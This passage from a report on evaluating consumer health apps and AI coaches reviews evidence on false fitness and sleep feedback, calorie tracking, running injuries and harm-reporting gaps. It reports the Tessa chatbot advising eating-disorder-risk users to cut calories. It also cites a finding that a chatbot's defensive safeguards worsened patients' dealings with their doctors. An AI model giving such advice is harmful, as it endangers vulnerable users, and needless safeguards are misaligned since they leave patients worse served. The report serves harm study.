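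The study's size would help because errors may be rare. If 2% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about 40 wrong answers, enough to estimate the share of wrong answers that people follow to within about 15 percentage points. Estimating it to within 5 points would take around 19,000 answers. That is a lot for clinicians to check, but a small fraction of the answers 200,000 people would receive.

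Apple's announcement mentions no control group or random assignment. If the study has neither, it can describe how people use the app but will have difficulty showing what the app causes. For example, people who share their health data may trust the answers more because personal answers are better, or because trusting people are more willing to share. The heavy users of Sweetch present the same problem, and having 200,000 participants would not solve it. A sample that large would also not make owners of recent iPhones who volunteer for a health study typical of the population.

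A comparison group is particularly important for Apple's aim of exploring whether health AI can prepare people for doctor's appointments. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that gave a random group of patients access to a chatbot. Compared with other patients, those with access were less satisfied overall, found communication with their physicians less smooth and were less inclined to follow medical advice. The paper attributes the direction of these changes to defensive safeguards built in during the AI's training. Apple's app may work differently, but participants who felt well prepared could still rate it a success in a survey even if their appointments went worse than they would have without the app.

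Apple could answer some of these questions by randomising features within the app. It could show a random half of participants a range or a confidence level with each answer, then compare how often each half acts on answers that clinicians later judge right or wrong. The study would not need to give anyone deliberately bad advice, because it would use the errors the system already makes.

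## Evidence of side effects: altered feedback, interviews and harm reports

A health app can affect people who ignore its advice, because a low step count or sleep score may change how they feel about themselves. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave people false numbers. Evidence on eating disorders, sleep anxiety and injuries is weaker, partly because few studies set out to look for harm.

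### False step counts

In *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets on Affect, Behavior*, Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023) gave adults an Apple Watch to wear for five weeks. The watch showed no step count in the first week. After that, one group saw accurate counts, another saw counts 40% too low and a third saw counts 40% too high. A fourth group saw accurate counts and also watched short videos about how people's beliefs about their activity can affect their health. The analysis covered 162 people, with 40 or 41 in each group.

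| Average change from the start | Accurate | Too low | Too high | Accurate, with videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (1–5) | +0.15 | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Self-esteem (1–5) | +0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Resting heart rate (beats a minute) | +0.8 | +3.9 | +3.6 | +0.9 |
| Average blood pressure (mmHg) | −2.4 | +1.7 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Actual steps a day | +211 | 0 | −275 | +166 |

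People who saw low counts came to see their activity as less adequate. Compared with the accurate group, they had worse mental health and self-esteem, ate more fatty food and less fresh produce, and had a higher heart rate and blood pressure. They also reported slightly more negative feelings, although this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Step counts did not detectably change in any group, so an evaluator who measured only walking would have missed these effects.

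The blood pressure result is less convincing than it looks. Blood pressure rose by similar amounts in three of the four groups, including the one that saw accurate counts and videos, so the fall in the group that saw accurate counts alone may have been the anomaly. Heart rate rose almost as much with high counts as with low ones, which is hard to explain if the harm comes from people thinking they have walked too little.

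Zahrt and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and did not correct for multiple tests. They compared the low-count and accurate groups on 17 outcomes besides beliefs about activity, and six differences had a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about one if the outcomes were unrelated. But none of the six has a p-value below 0.003, which the strictest common correction would require. The analysis left out 45 of the 207 participants, 30 of them because they did not complete the study. If low counts discouraged some people enough to make them quit, the results understate the harm.

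An error of 40% is extreme, but an ambitious goal might have a similar effect. Someone who walks 7,000 steps a day with a goal of 10,000 sees a shortfall every evening. This is a guess, because the experiment did not test goals. A company could easily check it by assigning users different goals at random and measuring mood as well as steps.

### False sleep scores

Semler and Harvey (2005) gave 22 people with insomnia false feedback about their sleep on three mornings and found that being told they had slept badly made them feel and function worse during the day. *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018) tested the same idea in 63 people with insomnia, using a watch that imitated a commercial sleep tracker. The watch showed 31 of them a good result when they got up and the other 32 a bad one, regardless of how they had slept.

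By evening, people given bad feedback felt less alert (by 0.79 standard deviations) and more tired (by 0.55) than people given good feedback. The difference in alertness means that nearly four in five people with good feedback felt more alert than the average person with bad feedback. Both groups scored similarly on a vigilance test, so the feedback seems to have affected how tired people felt more than how well they could concentrate. However, a study this small could easily miss a difference in vigilance of less than about 0.7 standard deviations.

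The study also had no group that received no feedback. Mood and alertness improved more during the morning in people who had received good scores, so some of the evening difference may reflect a benefit from good scores rather than harm from bad ones.

A single bad sleep score may matter less to people without insomnia. In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) emailed 54 people a score of either 92 or 22 out of 100, supposedly calculated from their sleep diaries. The bad score had no detectable effect on worry at bedtime or on sleep during the following week. But the study did not measure daytime tiredness, the outcome affected in people with insomnia, and real trackers give a new score every morning. The participants were supposed to be healthy sleepers, but they averaged 9.3 on a sleep questionnaire on which scores above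 5 usually indicate poor sleep.

Accurate feedback can help when it comes with guidance. *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables improve* reports a trial of 113 people with insomnia symptoms. Participants who got five weeks of real sleep data, with guidance on interpreting it, had milder symptoms at the end than those who got general sleep education. The trial does not show whether the data would have helped without the guidance.

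### Anxiety about sleep

Sleep specialists use the word orthosomnia for an excessive preoccupation with perfect sleep. Pham (2026), in *Orthosomnia*, explains that a tracker could make this worse because falling asleep depends partly on not trying to, and a nightly score gives people a reason to try harder and to worry about normal variation.

Nobody knows how common orthosomnia is. *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample* estimated that 3.0%, 8.6% or 14.0% of 523 adults had it, depending on how much preoccupation counted as a case. The definition also required people to own a sleep tracker, so someone who had worried about sleep for years would become a case by buying one. The figures therefore cannot show that trackers cause the worry. *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* objects that the questionnaire behind these estimates was designed for a different purpose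 and relies on statements by insomnia patients.

Most users don't think their sleep tracker has harmed them. Dion, Porteous and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,200 Canadians for *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions*, and 231 of them had used a sleep tracker. Nearly 45% of these users thought the tracker had improved their sleep, while about 4.5% reported a negative effect. The survey asked about both past and current use, so it could include people who had given up their tracker because it bothered them.

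In one survey, tracker users slept about an hour less than non-users, and the link between anxiety and short sleep was stronger among users. But anxious people who sleep badly have a reason to buy a tracker, and a single survey cannot distinguish that explanation from harm caused by the device.

### Calorie tracking and eating disorders

Surveys and trials give different results on whether diet and fitness trackers encourage disordered eating, such as severe dieting, bingeing or compulsive exercise. Moody, Ross and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 studies in *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology*. In seven of the eight one-off surveys that used an overall measure of disordered eating, tracker users had more symptoms than non-users. None of the three randomised trials found an increase in symptoms.

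| Participants | Tracker | Symptoms compared with no tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 262 female students | Fitbit for 10 days | Less food restriction and bingeing |
| 192 female students | MyFitnessPal for a month | No difference |
| 250 people trying to lose weight | MyFitnessPal for 15 weeks, spread over a year | No difference after 12 months |

Self-selection could explain the survey results, because people who already worry about their weight are more likely to count calories. In a survey of 1,357 people, users of calorie apps scored 0.94 standard deviations higher on disordered eating than people who had never used one. But among users, those who tracked to change their weight or shape scored 0.74 higher than those who tracked for health reasons, so motives may account for much of the difference.

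The trials were poorly suited to finding harm. *Social media use and weight bias internalization* reports that the one-month trial of MyFitnessPal, a calorie-counting app, excluded anyone who had ever had an eating disorder, anyone with a high risk score and anyone who had tracked their diet in the past year. These exclusions were a sensible precaution, but they removed the people the app was most likely to harm.

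Even without these exclusions, the trial would probably have missed harm to a minority. If an app worsened symptoms by one standard deviation in one user in 20 and had no effect on the rest, the average symptom score would worsen by only 0.05 standard deviations. A trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

Studies that follow people for longer are rare. In one with 1,446 participants, those who used diet or fitness apps as adolescents had more disordered eating in early adulthood. A later study of 138 of them found that disordered eating increased among people who used apps to manage their weight, but not among those who used them for healthy eating or exercise. A study of 68 female students found that more tracking at one point in the day preceded stronger intentions to restrict food at the next. This order of events makes harm more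 plausible, but a bad morning could increase both tracking and intentions to restrict food.

Interviews show how an app might cause harm, but not how often. For *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours*, Eikey (2021) interviewed 24 women, who described becoming fixated on numbers and said that the apps triggered or worsened their symptoms. Moody and colleagues note that some users get around warnings about very low calorie intake, or even find them motivating. A developer who counted how often the warnings appeared could wrongly conclude that they were working.

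The daily calorie limit matters most for evaluating recommenders because it is a recommendation. *A systematic search and review focusing on the influence of health-tracking technologies* cites two studies in which participants followed the app's limit without question. In another study, almost half the participants reported more guilt, worry or self-consciousness after using MyFitnessPal for a month.

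Moody and colleagues cite a clinic study in which 83% of patients with eating disorders who had used MyFitnessPal said it had contributed at least somewhat to their disorder. *Calorie tracking and energy balance* gives 73% for what appears to be the same study. Either figure is a reason for clinicians to ask patients about these apps, but patients may not know whether they would have become just as ill tracking their food in a notebook.

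An app can also improve one aspect of mental health and worsen another. *Effectiveness of mHealth interventions targeting physical activity, sedentary behaviour, sleep or nutrition*, a 2025 meta-analysis of trials with adolescents, found that trials with better eating-disorder outcomes also had worse anxiety and depression. The pattern comes from only two trials, but it is a good reason to measure more than the symptom an app targets.

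It would be unethical to give people with eating disorders a calorie counter to see whether it harms them, so researchers could recruit those who already use one and hide the calorie total or daily limit from a random half. If symptoms improved more in that half than in the other, the hidden feature was probably doing harm.

### The chatbot Tessa

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, was about to close its helpline, run by staff and volunteers, and was directing people to a chatbot called Tessa. In late May, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had advised her to count calories, weigh herself weekly and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. NEDA withdrew the chatbot within days.

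This is common weight-loss advice and would be acceptable for some people, but it was dangerous for Tessa's users, who were likely to have an eating disorder or be at risk of one. Checking the advice against general diet guidance might not have revealed the danger.

Researchers had tested the chatbot Tessa in a randomised trial of 700 women at risk of an eating disorder. Those who used it became less concerned about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list. But that version chose from replies that people had written in advance. The company running the chatbot later added generative AI, so the trial did not test the version that gave the advice.

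NEDA's chief executive said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa before the charity saw a reply of this kind. Unless someone was reading the conversations, this doesn't show that such replies were rare. It is unknown how many users received similar advice or whether it made any of them ill.

### Injuries after automated training advice

Wearable running coaches are among the few products that researchers have tested with injury as the main outcome. Van Hooren, Plasqui and Meijer (2024), in *The Effect of Wearable-Based Real-Time Feedback on Running Injuries and Running Performance*, gave 220 recreational runners pressure-sensitive insoles linked to a phone. For a randomly chosen half, the phone also gave spoken instructions during runs, such as to take quicker steps or change speed. These instructions were meant to reduce strain on the part of the leg under the most load.

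| Comparison | Injury rate with instructions, relative to without | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| By assigned group | 1.11 | 0.70 |
| By the instructions people actually received | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Only people who followed the protocol | 0.67 | 0.30 |

The paper concludes that the instructions may reduce injuries, but that conclusion depends on the second row, which loses the protection of random assignment. A third of the runners in the analysis used the wrong settings, and those who set up the device correctly may have been more careful in other ways. If ordinary customers make the same mistakes, the first row better indicates what would happen in practice. Even that comparison left out 60 of the 220 runners.

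The trial tested advice on technique and speed, not a training plan, since runners chose when and how far to run. It also excluded anyone with a recent leg injury.

There is better evidence on which runs are risky. *How much running is too much* (2025) followed 5,200 runners and found more overuse injuries when a single run was over 10% longer than the longest run of the previous 30 days. Week-to-week changes in distance showed no such relationship. A coaching app that limited only weekly distance could therefore suggest a 14 km run to someone whose longest recent run was 10 km, as long as it shortened the other runs that week.

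Evaluators could use the finding to check an app's suggestions before anyone follows them, although the study did not test automated advice. There is still no good estimate of how often automated training plans injure people or lead to overtraining.

### Why trials of benefit miss harm

Most trials don't look for harm systematically. In *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of self-help tools for young people. Only 12 described how they checked for adverse events, and only 8 reported them as an outcome. Adverse events are unwanted medical events during a study, whether or not the tool caused them. Without a clinician involved, a user who gets worse may not recognise the problem, and nobody else may notice.

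Harm reporting is similar in physical health research. Six of the 12 trials in *The Effect and Safety of App-Based Interventions for Populations With Osteoarthritis* did not mention adverse events, and neither did 9 of the 17 studies in *Effectiveness of mHealth Interventions Aimed at Promoting Physical Activity*, a 2026 review of apps for workers. *Invisible Harms, Visible Benefits* covers 309 studies of exercise programmes for people with neurodevelopmental conditions. Only 14 had planned their harm monitoring in advance, and only one checked for harm after the programme ended.

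The number of harms reported depends heavily on how researchers ask about them. Jain, Norman and colleagues (2021), in *Using Postmarket Surveillance to Assess Safety-Related Events in a Digital Rehabilitation App*, searched messages from users of Kaia, an exercise app for back pain. Of 138,337 users, 125 (0.09%) had reported an adverse event, most often increased pain, but the app had never asked about them. *Validity, Accuracy, and Safety Assessment of an Aerobic Interval Training* actively recorded adverse events in a study of app-guided interval training. Of 75 people, 29 (39%) had one, including 12 (16%) during the training itself. The second study involved harder exercise and counted minor problems such as skin irritation from electrodes, but these differences are unlikely to explain why even the 16% rate is more than 170 times the rate for Kaia.

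People who are harmed may also leave without explanation, and the Kaia data suggest that this happened. Users were active for an average of 7 days, so at most about 7% of them can have reached 100 days. However, among the people who reported an event and whose use was known, 39% had at least 100 active days. Long-term users had more time to get hurt, but they were probably also more willing to report it than someone whose back hurt after the second session, who could just delete the app.

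A trial can badly undercount harms if researchers question only the participants who stay. Suppose 200 people start an exercise programme and 10 are injured. Eight of the injured quit, along with 42 others. If researchers question only the remaining 150, they find two injuries, a rate of 1.3%, when the true rate was 5%.

Small trials can also miss harm, especially when injuries are common anyway. When planning their trial, Van Hooren and colleagues assumed that 29% of runners would be injured within six months without any instructions. If an app raised that to 35%, six more runners in every 100 would be injured, but a trial would need about 950 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The osteoarthritis trials that recorded events found 59 events among 197 app users and 48 among 200 people with usual care. The odds ratio was 1.33 (95% interval 0.84 to 2.12), which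 is compatible with either slightly lower odds of harm or twice the odds.

### The rule of three

A study in which nobody is injured does not show that the risk is zero. If the true risk per person is $p$, the chance of seeing no injuries among $n$ people is $(1-p)^n$. The highest risk still reasonably compatible with that result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

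With 300 users and no injuries, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 1%. Google's AI coach had more than 500,000 users in its preview, so a harm that affected 1% of them would affect more than 5,000 people.

| Users with no recorded injuries | Highest plausible rate if all injuries are recorded | If one injury in four is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 12% |
| 300 | 1% | 4% |
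| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The last column matters because the rule holds only if researchers learn of every injury. If they learn of only a share $s$, the limit becomes roughly $3/(ns)$. A small trial in which researchers contact everyone, including those who quit, can therefore give better evidence of safety than a much larger one that relies on complaints.

### What a harm-monitoring plan would record

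A good plan is to ask everyone the same questions at fixed times, such as whether they have been injured, skipped meals, felt guilty about a missed session or stopped using the app because it upset them, and to contact people who have left as well. Any comparison group needs the same questions, because asking about pain can make people notice more of it.

Each report should include enough detail to judge whether the advice was responsible. The record for Maria, Said's invented runner, might look like this:

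| Information | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Muscle strain during an interval session; no running for two weeks |
| Advice | App suggested the session after a week of hard training |
| Response | User followed the suggestion despite feeling exhausted |
| Data used | Heart rate variability; app did not ask about tiredness |
| Software | Version number and date |
| Severity | Not serious; no hospital treatment |
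| Link to the advice | Probable, according to a clinician outside the company |
| Follow-up | Recovered; contacted again after a month |

The entry on her response helps evaluators distinguish bad advice from over-reliance. They also need to know how many people they asked, how many answered and how many suggestions people followed, since 15 injuries in 300 workouts is a much higher rate than 15 in 30,000.

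Judging whether a digital tool caused a reported harm is often hard. *Adverse Events Reporting in Digital Interventions Evaluations for Psychosis* collected 593 reports from 18 evaluations. The research teams had linked only 4.9% of the events to the digital tool or the trial, but 9.6% of the reports were too vague to show what had happened to the person, and therefore whether the tool was responsible.

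The plan should also set a limit in advance, such as an injury rate above which the company will pause a type of workout. Otherwise, the company can always decide to wait for more data when the rate rises.

### Legal requirements

In 2026, a company's legal duties depend largely on what it says its product is for. In the European Union, software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is generally a medical device. Its maker must evaluate clinical evidence, collect safety data throughout the product's life, and normally report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and public health threats. These duties do not apply to software intended only for lifestyle and wellbeing, because it is not a medical device.

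The United States makes a similar distinction. Device manufacturers must generally tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. But under its policy on general wellness products, updated in January 2026, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for low-risk products that only encourage a healthy lifestyle. Neither system requires a randomised trial for every device.

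Two apps that suggest the same stretching routine could therefore fall under different rules if one is sold as a treatment for back pain and the other as a way to stay flexible. Even for medical devices, a muscle strain that heals in two weeks would not normally count as a serious injury. Evaluators who want to know how often a coaching app causes minor injuries like this will usually have to collect the data themselves.
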